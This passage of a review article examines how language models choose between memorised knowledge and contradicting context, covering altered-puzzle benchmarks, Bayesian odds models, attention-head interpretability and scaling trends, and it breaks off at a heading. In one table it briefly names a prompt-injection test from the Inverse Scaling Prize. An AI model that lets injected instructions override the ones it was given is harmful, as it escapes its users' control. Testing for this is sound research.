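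The image problems show how recognizing the original problem can make a model less accurate on the variant. Many of them use famous optical illusions, and several OpenAI models tended to name the illusion before answering. One of these models, GPT-4.5, scored 91% on the originals and 18% on the variants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which usually didn't name the illusion, scored 63% and 38%.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models on them. o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%, while five small open models solved between 22.1% and 49.7%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe leading models as close to perfect on the original puzzles. They also say that people do significantly better on the variants, but give no accuracy figure for people.

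In one of their puzzles, a condemned man must choose the safest of three rooms. In the usual version, the lions in one room haven't eaten for three years, so they must be dead. In the variant, they haven't eaten for three days, and the fire in another room is in a fireplace. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all chose the lions' room and explained that after three days without food the animals would be dead or too weak to harm him. The answer key's choice, a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", is debatable, but the models' claim about the lions makes sense only in the original puzzle.

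### How many errors are recitations

Between 28% and 60% of a model's wrong answers to the unpuzzles contained a near-copy of the old solution. Including solutions that borrowed only some assumption or step from the original raises the share to between 73% and 91%. These figures are far above the 1.0% to 3.2% that Tighidet and colleagues found with Wikipedia passages. One study used human judgement of whole solutions and the other compared final answers, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. A disguised copy of a famous puzzle is more likely than an unfamiliar document to trigger a specific learned solution.

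RoR-Bench and PHANTOM RECALL provide no comparable count. Yan and colleagues marked answers only as right or wrong. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that recalled solutions dominate the errors, but their detailed classification sorts reasoning steps into categories such as "unsupported assumption" and "cascading error", and no category is specific to recitation.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, measured borrowing within the reasoning itself. For 164 altered maths problems and puzzles, they compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. Their contamination ratio is

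*S* = (number of paragraphs more similar to the original solution) ÷ (total number of paragraphs).

Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original problem's solution more closely than the altered problem's, then fell sharply. The measure is rough because solutions to nearly identical problems share much of their vocabulary, and a tiny difference in similarity can decide which solution a paragraph is matched to.

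The reworded puzzles, such as the one about football fans, test whether the familiar wording causes the errors. Malek and colleagues reworded 64 unpuzzles, and all nine models they tested scored higher on the new versions, by 5 points (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o). o1 scored 77% on the originals, 50% on the unpuzzles and 59% on the reworded versions, so removing the familiar wording closed only a third of the gap between its scores on the originals and the unpuzzles. The underlying structure may still have suggested the old solution, or some of the "trivial" problems may be less obvious than their creators intended. o3 had no gap on these 64 puzzles, scoring 73% on the originals and 75% on the unpuzzles.

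### When only the numbers change

RoR-Bench's rule against merely changing numbers is based on the assumption that models cope well with new numbers. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found that they sometimes don't. In their problem, which was not famous when they began, a girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, for example, the answer is seven.

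The researchers tried four pairs of numbers, with at least 30 attempts for each combination of model, numbers and prompt. GPT-4o averaged 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%, while most other models of the time scored well below 40%. Accuracy varied widely with the numbers used, and GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair and almost never with another. Yet models had little trouble when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer and needs the same addition. They could add the numbers but did not reliably work out that Alice counts as her brother's sister.

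This matters for the altered puzzles because it shows that accuracy can collapse for reasons other than a memorised solution. A model might find one altered puzzle hard just because of its particular numbers. Across 97 or 158 puzzles, such effects should make some versions harder and others easier and largely cancel out, so they can't explain the average drops. They are still a good reason not to draw conclusions from one failed puzzle.

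Reasoning models did better on later versions of the Alice problem but were still inconsistent. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8%. DS-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, scored 0.3%, although it solved 94.3% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. Another reasoning model of the same size, also built on Qwen, scored 69.8% on the friends version, so the 0.3% may reflect one consistent misreading rather than a general inability to reason.

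The study also shows how quickly such a test can become unreliable. Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the next month and solved it almost every time, but did badly on a similar problem about Alice and Bob that the researchers had not yet released. They suspected that Claude's training data included the published problem. When they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice problem, it showed the same pattern. This doesn't prove that Claude was trained on the problem, but a newer model's success on an old altered puzzle may be recitation.

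### Is the model correcting a typing error?

Someone who types out a well-known puzzle with one word wrong has often made a mistake, and a helpful reader would answer the puzzle they meant. The answer to the original puzzle may therefore be a sensible guess about what the user wanted.

The objection is convincing for some items. In a classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along an edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight equally likely combinations, so the probability of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the PHANTOM RECALL variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes the probability 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. But picking one particular direction at random is close to nonsense, and one model's output explicitly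 interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A user who meant clockwise could easily correct the misreading.

This argument is less convincing for the chameleons, because the number 15 doesn't look like a mistake. It also doesn't excuse a model that gives the old solution without mentioning the discrepancy, as some models did in the unpuzzle tests.

Yan and colleagues tested the objection by telling models to follow the literal wording of the problems, which were guaranteed to be correct. They also tried giving models the original problem and its solution as an example, and giving them other altered problems with solutions. The table gives accuracy on the altered text problems.

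| Model | No help (%) | Told to read literally (%) | Original shown (%) | Original shown and told to read literally (%) | Five other altered problems shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 38.2 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8 | 35.4 | 29.5 | 38.5 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 41.3 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini (high) | 24.9 | 31.0 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
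| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 27.9 | 23.8 | 31.4 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 20.9 | 31.9 | 24.6 | 34.9 | 33.0 |

Across all the models, the guarantee raised average accuracy on altered problems from about 21% to 26%, still about 44 points below accuracy on the originals under the same instruction. If the models were only correcting what they took to be mistakes, the guarantee should have restored most of the lost accuracy. o1 did best, but it failed half the altered problems even when it had the original puzzle for comparison and was told to read literally.

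The habit of correcting errors may be strong enough to override the instruction, but in that case the objection no longer defends the behaviour. Jang and colleagues give examples of this habit. Told that a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile", a reasoning model decided that this must mean temporarily infertile and solved the standard Fibonacci problem about breeding rabbits. In another case, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and the model took that statement for a typing error. Assuming a mistake is reasonable when the user has given no sign that the wording is deliberate, but in these cases the user had said outright that it was.

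Warnings can also lower accuracy on the original problems. Most models lost little when told to read literally, but Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers noticed that models became too strict, for instance refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem had not defined "fair". Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a longer prompt to tell models to read the problem twice and not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations. This raised the accuracy of the five open models by 4.7 to 10.1 points, about the same gain as in RoR-Bench.

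### Problems with no solution

Some alterations make a problem unsolvable. RoR-Bench has 32 text problems of this kind, such as finding the odd ball with a balance that doesn't work properly. The correct response is to say that there is no solution, which o1 did 13.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. Adding the literal-reading instruction and one worked example of an unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5's score from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's only to 11.3%.

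The problems with no solution lower the overall scores slightly. Without them, o1's accuracy on the altered text problems would be about 34% instead of 29.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's would be about 28% instead of 22.7%. Most of the failures were therefore on solvable problems.

Jang and colleagues discarded variants that were unsolvable, invalid or had an unchanged answer, which left 84 of 1,100 machine-written maths variants. Discarding the unsolvable ones makes marking easier, but it also means the benchmark can't test whether a model notices that a question makes no sense, which users need it to do.

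It would be better to keep unsolvable problems and score them separately. A model should get credit for identifying the condition that makes a problem impossible, even if it then answers the version the user probably meant. It should get no credit for answering that version without comment. The original problems need to be scored in the same way, because otherwise a model that calls everything unsolvable would get full marks. Zhang and colleagues' strict accuracy metric already works like this for documents, requiring a model to answer when it has enough information and decline when it doesn't.

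### Models of 2026

The closest thing to an update is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that a day has passed.

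Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. These errors weren't necessarily recitation, since a model can invent a new trick, but memory played a part. To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

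A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The researchers excluded trials in which participants already knew the riddle, so participants had no memorised answer to resist, and the result doesn't show that people are good at resisting one. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles well.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the average. It scored 91% across both kinds of riddle, so it must have solved at least 82% of the altered ones, about as many as the people did. Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, had one of the largest drops. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, so the results don't show how these systems perform in the mode many people would choose for a puzzle.

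The failure has probably shrunk since 2024. On the unpuzzles, GPT-4o lost 56 points and o3, released less than a year later, lost 13. But the published results for RoR-Bench, the unpuzzles and PHANTOM RECALL all come from models released by mid-2025, and there appears to be no published rerun on the leading models of late 2026. A rerun with the same puzzles would be hard to interpret because the altered versions have been online for more than a year. A proper test of today's models would need new alterations, each with a reworded control.

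## How a model settles between context and memory

Suppose a model has learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and a document in its prompt says that the capital is London. A simple way to picture the choice is to treat the learned answer as a bet and the document as evidence against it:

odds of the memorised answer after reading = prior odds ÷ strength of the contrary evidence.

The prior odds compare the two answers before the model reads the document. At 99 to 1, the model gives Warsaw 99 times the probability of London. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the document would be to name London if London were the capital than if Warsaw were. With a strength of 20, the odds fall to 99 ÷ 20 = 4.95 to 1, and Warsaw has a probability of 4.95 ÷ 5.95, or about 83%. A model that has learned less about Poland might start at 4 to 1. The same document lowers its odds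 to 0.2 to 1, which gives Warsaw a probability of about 17%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, applied to two answers. The document shifted both models' odds by the same factor, but the first still favours Warsaw and the second now favours London. A better-informed model can therefore resist the same document more even if it weighs evidence the same way, so its context-following rate alone can't show whether the resistance comes from its prior knowledge or from how it weighs evidence.

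Some evidence fits this explanation. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 false statements like the one about London. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, and counted how often each country appeared in Pythia's training text, which is public. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave the memorised capital. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models, which also recalled more facts when nothing contradicted them, gave the memorised answer more often (the rank correlation with size was 0.53). The link between a country's frequency and how often a model gave the memorised capital was clear in 17 of the 31 models.

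### Where real models depart from the formula

Yu and colleagues found that models adopted obscure capitals as wrong answers more readily than famous ones, the opposite of what the formula suggests. A model presumably finds Beijing a likelier answer to a question about capitals than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, so Warsaw's prior odds should be lower against Beijing than against Palikir, and Beijing should displace Warsaw more easily. The formula could still fit this result if the sentence about Beijing is weaker evidence because the model knows which country Beijing belongs to. But then the strength of the evidence also depends on what the model has learned, and the two terms are no longer separate.

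Augenstein reports that context changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. This is surprising because the training text contains several answers to a question about a changing fact, such as who leads a country, so the prior for any one answer should be weak and easy to overturn.

The wording of the question can matter more than either term. When the prompt ended in a plain question, Qwen3-32B gave the memorised capital 2.1% of the time. When it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words about another country), the figure was 95.2%. "Of course" arguably invites common knowledge, but Fouilhé and colleagues also tried the sentence without those two words, and the smaller Qwen3-14B went from 0.0% to 71.0%. (Their abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of phrasing, while their detailed results give 95.)

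Even irrelevant text changes how often a model repeats a false statement from its context. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital from 29% to 93%. When the paragraph came before the false statement instead, the rate was about 41%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by up to 38.8 points.

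Repetition had a more uniform effect. With one extra copy of the false statement, every Pythia model gave the false capital at least 85% of the time. A second copy of a sentence adds no new information, so a careful reader would not change the odds. A reader who mistook it for an independent source would apply the factor of 20 twice, 20 × 20 = 400, and in the opening example the probability of Warsaw would fall from 83% to about 20%.

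Changing "is London" to "is not London" in the prompt lowered Pythia-12B's rate of answering with the named city by 42 points but hardly affected Pythia-160M's. Treating a denial much like an assertion suggests that the smaller model copies the city from the prompt rather than weighing evidence, but researchers have to look inside a model to find out which it is doing.

### From a prompt to an answer

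The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to the vector at every position:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much to draw from every earlier token and what to pass on. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), for example, identifies two heads that carry a country's name to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it to predict the capital. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. Many researchers think that these layers hold most of a model's factual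 knowledge. Augenstein questions this, because her group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons they examined without changing the predictions much.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, called a logit. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens:

logit of Warsaw − logit of London = ln(probability of Warsaw ÷ probability of London).

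Taking logarithms also turns the division in the odds formula into a subtraction. Because the final vector is a sum of updates, researchers can estimate how much each head adds to or subtracts from Warsaw's lead. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall as this kind of sum. When a prompt asks which sport an athlete plays, some heads attend to the athlete's name, others to the words about sport, and others to both. Each head adds support for several answers, and the correct one gets the largest total. The odds formula is therefore at least a natural way to describe the calculation, although each head's update depends on what earlier layers have written.

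A head that seems to support Warsaw may have little effect on the answer, because later layers can cancel its contribution. Activation patching tests whether a head affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and records its internal values, or activations. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the second. If the answer changes, that activation helped determine it.

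Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used a version called path patching. Their first prompt contained the false capital, and the second had a meaningless placeholder instead. They reran the first prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the second, and held every other head's output at its original value. If this reduced the false capital's lead, the head had been helping to put that capital in the answer.

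### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues estimated how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured the memorised or the false capital, then multiplied the output of selected heads by different factors. Multiplying the output of one "memory head" by −0.7 raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of memorised ones from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising the memorised share only to about 50%.

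This head promotes words related to geography, so it probably isn't a general switch between memory and context. When the researchers used the same setting on facts about other subjects, such as which company developed a product, the model gave both the memorised and the false answers less often and other answers more often.

Jin and colleagues traced this process through the layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models. Early feed-forward layers enrich the representation of the words in the prompt. Attention then moves information about the question to the final position, first the relation ("capital of") and then the country. In the later layers, some heads retrieve the memorised capital and others copy the false one from the prompt, and the conflict arises where their outputs are combined. The memorised answer became more likely when the researchers stopped the final position from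 attending to the false capital, and less likely when they blocked attention to the country's name in the false statement. The second result suggests that the model uses the name to look up what it has learned.

They also gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about the same capital. It chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but now mostly by copying it from the prompt, so an answer that agrees with the model's memory can still come from the prompt.

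Removing the heads that Jin and colleagues had identified changed behaviour in all eight models they tested. For capitals, removing context heads raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. They call these heads universal because the ones found with capitals also worked for other kinds of fact, but their effect varied. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the memorised share by 39 points for capitals and 32 for official languages, but only by 12 to 14 for the other two kinds of fact. They didn't test how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities.

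### Heads that switch roles

A head's role can reverse when the conflict takes a slightly different form. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2B false capitals either in a single sentence or in a coherent passage. They identified the four heads whose removal most raised the false answer's probability when it came in a single sentence. Removing two of those heads lowered that probability when the answer came in a passage. For one of the two, removal raised the probability by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

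Combining interventions was also unreliable. With the coherent passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 after the most helpful single-head removal and to 0.24 after the best three removals, but only to 0.14 after the best ten. Each head's input includes the output of earlier heads, so removing one can change what later heads do. Li, Chen and Tong conclude that influential heads contribute to both memory and context, with the balance depending on the input.

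Attempts to repeat an earlier study support the same conclusion. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced how recalling a fact competes with copying a false one, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a few specialised attention heads largely decide the outcome in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised, and many of them supported the true answer. Support for "Google" also dropped markedly when the second sentence became a question. The original wording lets a model finish the second sentence by copying the first, so some of what looked like accepting a new fact was probably repetition.

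### When "doctor" means "forest"

When a prompt redefines a word, it stipulates the meaning rather than offering evidence that the model might reasonably doubt, so the model should give the usual meaning no weight. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured how much weight models still give the usual meaning.

The design follows the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop's experiments of the 1930s, in which people were slow to name the colour of the ink when the word spelled a different colour. In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must then give a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has no strong associations, such as "class". The two possible answers stay the same, so any difference in the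 model's responses comes from the associations of "doctor".

Wang's score is the log odds of the correct answer over the tempting one, and interference is the amount by which the familiar word lowers it:

*S* = ln *P*(forest) − ln *P*(hospital)

interference = average *S* with neutral words − *S* with "doctor".

For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, *S* was about 16.6 with neutral words and 8.0 with "doctor", so the interference was about 8.6 nats. (Each nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.) At 8.0, the odds still favoured "forest" by about 3,000 to 1, so a test that counted only right and wrong answers would have missed the interference.

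Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four kinds of prompt, on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in all 11, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats, which divides the odds of the correct answer by 4 to 15. He also asked for a related word (or a synonym, for opposites) without any redefinition, to measure how strongly each model already preferred the tempting answer. The last column of the table shows how much interference rose with each extra nat of that preference.

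| Kind of redefinition | Example | Tempting answer | Average interference (nats) | Extra interference per nat of prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 0.20 |
| Another sense or entity | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 0.19 |

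A stronger familiar association thus predicts more interference for three of the four kinds. If a model combined its prior with the definition exactly according to the odds formula, and the neutral words carried no prior preference of their own, each extra nat of prior preference should add a full nat of interference. The measured increases are a fifth of that or less, so the definition seems to cancel most, but not all, of the familiar preference. This comparison is rough, because Wang didn't set out to estimate how the models weight their priors, and noise in the measurements would also make the relationship look weaker.

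The opposites may behave differently because they were the only items that asked for a synonym. Also, some of the other redefinitions aren't really new, since models have already learned that a jaguar can be a car and that a thread can be a computing process.

### Restoring the new meaning

Wang then used activation patching to find out what would undo the interference. He worked with the opposites in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and copied activations from the neutral prompt into the prompt with the familiar word. For "small means big", he patched three positions: the word being defined ("small"), its new meaning ("big"), and "small" again in the question. He measured the result as

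recovery = (patched score − conflict score) ÷ (neutral score − conflict score),

where 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the interference has gone. (These scores use logits, but they measure the same lead of one answer over the other.)

Patching all three positions gave average recoveries of 0.92 to 1.06. Patching only the two occurrences of the familiar word gave 0.59 to 0.89 at the same layers. Recovering this much from those two positions is unsurprising, because they are where the prompts differ, and replacing their activations early in the network is close to replacing the words.

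The position of the new meaning is more interesting, because "big" appears there in both prompts. When Wang took the activation at that position from a different item and kept the other two patches the same, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was below zero in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, the matching patch lowered the tempting answer's logit by 3.7 and barely changed the correct answer's. The mismatched patch lowered the tempting answer's logit by 6.0, but it also lowered the correct answer's by 8.0. Suppressing the tempting answer is therefore not enough if the patch also suppresses the correct one.

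However, the mismatched activation usually came from an item with a different new meaning, so it may have failed because it carried the wrong word rather than because it broke a link between "small" and "big". Wang acknowledges this and suggests taking the mismatched activation from items with the same new meaning. The patching also covers only opposites, the one group in which prior preference didn't predict interference, so it can't explain why stronger associations interfere more in the other groups.

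### Copying comes before suppression

Models can learn to copy from the prompt and to hold back a copied answer at different times. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested three Pythia models over the course of training on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". For a period early in training, the models preferred "John", the name that appears twice. In the model with 160 million parameters, the correct name beat the repeated one in only 31.7% of sentences after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, even though the model's general ability to predict text had been improving.

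At this low point, some heads were already copying the repeated name to the end of the sentence. Replacing their output with an average from sentences without repetition improved the model's preference. To check that the heads copied names, the researchers changed the name the heads received from its first mention, and the heads' output shifted towards the substitute.

The head that later does most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at the low point, when it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the fully trained head into the early model and changed nothing else. Across the three model sizes, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would have brought.

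Completing these sentences doesn't depend on any learned fact, and both names are in the prompt, so the study doesn't directly test conflicts with memory. But it does show that a model can learn to copy before it learns to restrain copying. Something similar might explain why "is not London" had so little effect on the smallest Pythia model, though neither study tests that connection. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in GPT-2 and OLMo models, but not necessarily with the same heads, and they don't know why copying develops first.

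### How little of this comes from frontier models

All this internal evidence comes from open models, most of them small by current standards. Wang patched models of up to 2 billion parameters, and Jin and colleagues removed heads from models of up to 13 billion. Fouilhé and colleagues went up to 32 billion, but there they only measured which answer each layer favoured, without intervening. In every model family, a clear preference emerged only in the second half of the layers. They also limited answers to ten tokens and left out the usual chat formatting, so their results don't show what these models do when they can reason first. Patching requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outside researchers for their leading systems.

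The findings may not carry over unchanged to newer models. Specialised heads were less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B than in older models, and a country's frequency made no difference in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their own frequency estimates, which came from general word counts, don't match Qwen's training data. As described earlier, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also accepted a bare false sentence almost regardless of the subject's fame, although their prior odds should be highest for famous subjects. They may have learned to treat a statement in the prompt as an instruction about what to answer, though their answers alone aren't enough to tell. If so, the odds formula doesn't describe how these models choose an answer.

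## What model size, reasoning and training change

The odds formula alone doesn't predict whether larger models will follow a contradictory context more or less often. A larger model has usually learned facts and familiar phrases more firmly, which raises the prior odds of the memorised answer. It is also better at using instructions and examples, which makes the context stronger evidence. Whether it follows the context more or less often on a given task depends on which effect grows faster with size, and early studies found both outcomes.

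### Larger models

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models trained with more computing power do worse, whether that power went into more parameters or more data. They awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions and attribute the failures on four of the winning tasks to strong priors. The table describes those four tasks and shows the results when other researchers later tried them on bigger models.

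| Task | What the model has to do | Trend in bigger models | Trend with one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation in a new way | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning, such as π = 462 | Falls | Flat |
| Prompt Injection | Obey an earlier instruction to ignore later ones | Falls | Falls, then rises |

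One item in Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence in which "priors" is misspelled as "prios". The test compares the probabilities the model gives the two spellings as the next word. Small models usually kept the misspelling, while larger ones corrected it more often. Human annotators agreed with the expected answers on every item they checked in all four tasks, so unclear questions probably don't explain the failures. But the contest rewarded people for finding failures, so its results don't show that such tasks are common.

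Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on four of Google's PaLM models, ranging from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four, including Redefine and Prompt Injection.

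On several tasks where performance recovered with scale, including Resisting Correction, the largest PaLM model still did about as well as the smallest or worse. The evidence for the upturn also comes from very few models, because only four sizes were tested.

Adding one worked example (a demonstration) to the prompt ended the steady decline in accuracy as models grew on all four remaining tasks. It changed the shape of the curves more than it improved accuracy. On six of the ten tasks whose curves were now U-shaped or flat, including Memo Trap, Redefine and Prompt Injection, the largest model still scored lower than the smallest or only slightly higher.

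*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) found a clearer advantage for larger models. The prompts contained examples with swapped labels, so that a positive film review was labelled negative. Small models tended to keep labelling new reviews the usual way, while large models were better at following the swapped labels.

These results are compatible if priors and the ability to use context grow at different rates. In an invented example, a small model favours the usual answer by 2 to 1, and the prompt shifts the odds against that answer by a factor of 10. The odds fall to 0.2 to 1, so the model follows the prompt 83% of the time. A medium-sized model starts at 100 to 1 and the prompt shifts the odds by a factor of 50, which leaves them at 2 to 1, so it follows the prompt only 33% of the time. A large model starts at 1,000 to 1, but the prompt shifts the odds by a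 factor of 10,000, so it follows the prompt 91% of the time. The curve is U-shaped even though both the prior odds and the prompt's effect increase with model size. The same calculation shows why examples help. If a demonstration made the prompt's effect five times as strong, the medium-sized model would follow it 71% of the time.

Wei and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as writing a correct sentence. Small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it. This doesn't fit Resisting Correction, where small models scored well. They may have simply copied the text, which is easier than deciding when to copy. Dahiya and Blondin's finding that models learn to copy before they learn to restrain copying is consistent with this. A high score from a small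 model on such a task is therefore poor evidence that it follows instructions.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in newer models. Larger models generally used context better when they answered questions from Wikipedia passages or checked real claims against evidence from the internet, but they generally did worse on CounterFact, a set of simple artificial statements. The CounterFact trend is uncertain, because a separate analysis of the Qwen models found no correlation between size and performance on that dataset.

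The prize's published curves end with two older models, PaLM and an early version of GPT-4. That version of GPT-4 corrected a spelling mistake that it should have repeated. The closest recent evidence is a small test by Thota and colleagues, in which leading models sometimes reverted to a symbol's standard meaning. That test used different problems, so its results can't extend the prize's curves to current models.

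### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Tighidet and colleagues tested whether this helps with unfamiliar documents by comparing two versions of OLMo-3-7B on MemoReason's reasoning questions. The Think version, which uses a chain of thought, scored 15.0 points higher than the Instruct version on real documents and 12.6 points higher on fictitious ones, so its gap between real and fictitious documents was 2.4 points wider.

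The extra 2.4 points do not come from questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, as a breakdown of the results shows.

| Reasoning questions | Instruct: change on fictitious documents (points) | Think: change on fictitious documents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | −7.8 | −8.1 |
| Answer stays the same | −6.0 | −3.2 |
| Document lacks the answer | +4.2 | −5.5 |
| Average | −3.2 | −5.6 |

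Unanswerable questions account for all of the widening. The Instruct version was better at declining to answer when the document was fictitious, and the Think version was worse. On questions whose answers changed, the two versions lost almost the same amount, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model depend more on familiar content. The two versions were also trained differently, so their chains of thought may not be the only cause.

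GPT-OSS-20B allows a cleaner comparison because users can set how much effort the same model puts into reasoning.

| Effort | Real documents (%) | Fictitious documents (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

GPT-OSS-20B was most accurate at medium reasoning effort on both kinds of document. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds was significant at every effort level, but its size did not differ significantly between levels, so extra effort neither removed the gap nor clearly widened it. GPT-OSS-20B is fourth on the MemoReason leaderboard, which uses its low-effort scores. It would be third with its medium-effort score if the other models' scores stayed the same.

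Altered puzzles show a similar pattern with much larger gaps. Yan and colleagues tested two models on RoR-Bench's original problems and their variants, with and without long thinking. Thinking raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 73.7% to 81.9% on the originals, but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the variants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.0% on the originals and fell from 26.8% to 25.1% on the variants.

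A likely reason is that a long chain of thought helps a model carry out a solution but doesn't necessarily help it detect that the problem has changed. If the model starts by treating two cars driving apart as driving towards each other, more careful arithmetic won't correct the mistake. Reasoning models did better than others on Malek and colleagues' unpuzzles, but that comparison was between different models, whereas Yan and colleagues compared the same models with thinking on and off. Both models they tested date from early 2025, though, and newer ones may use thinking more effectively.

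### Showing the model what to do

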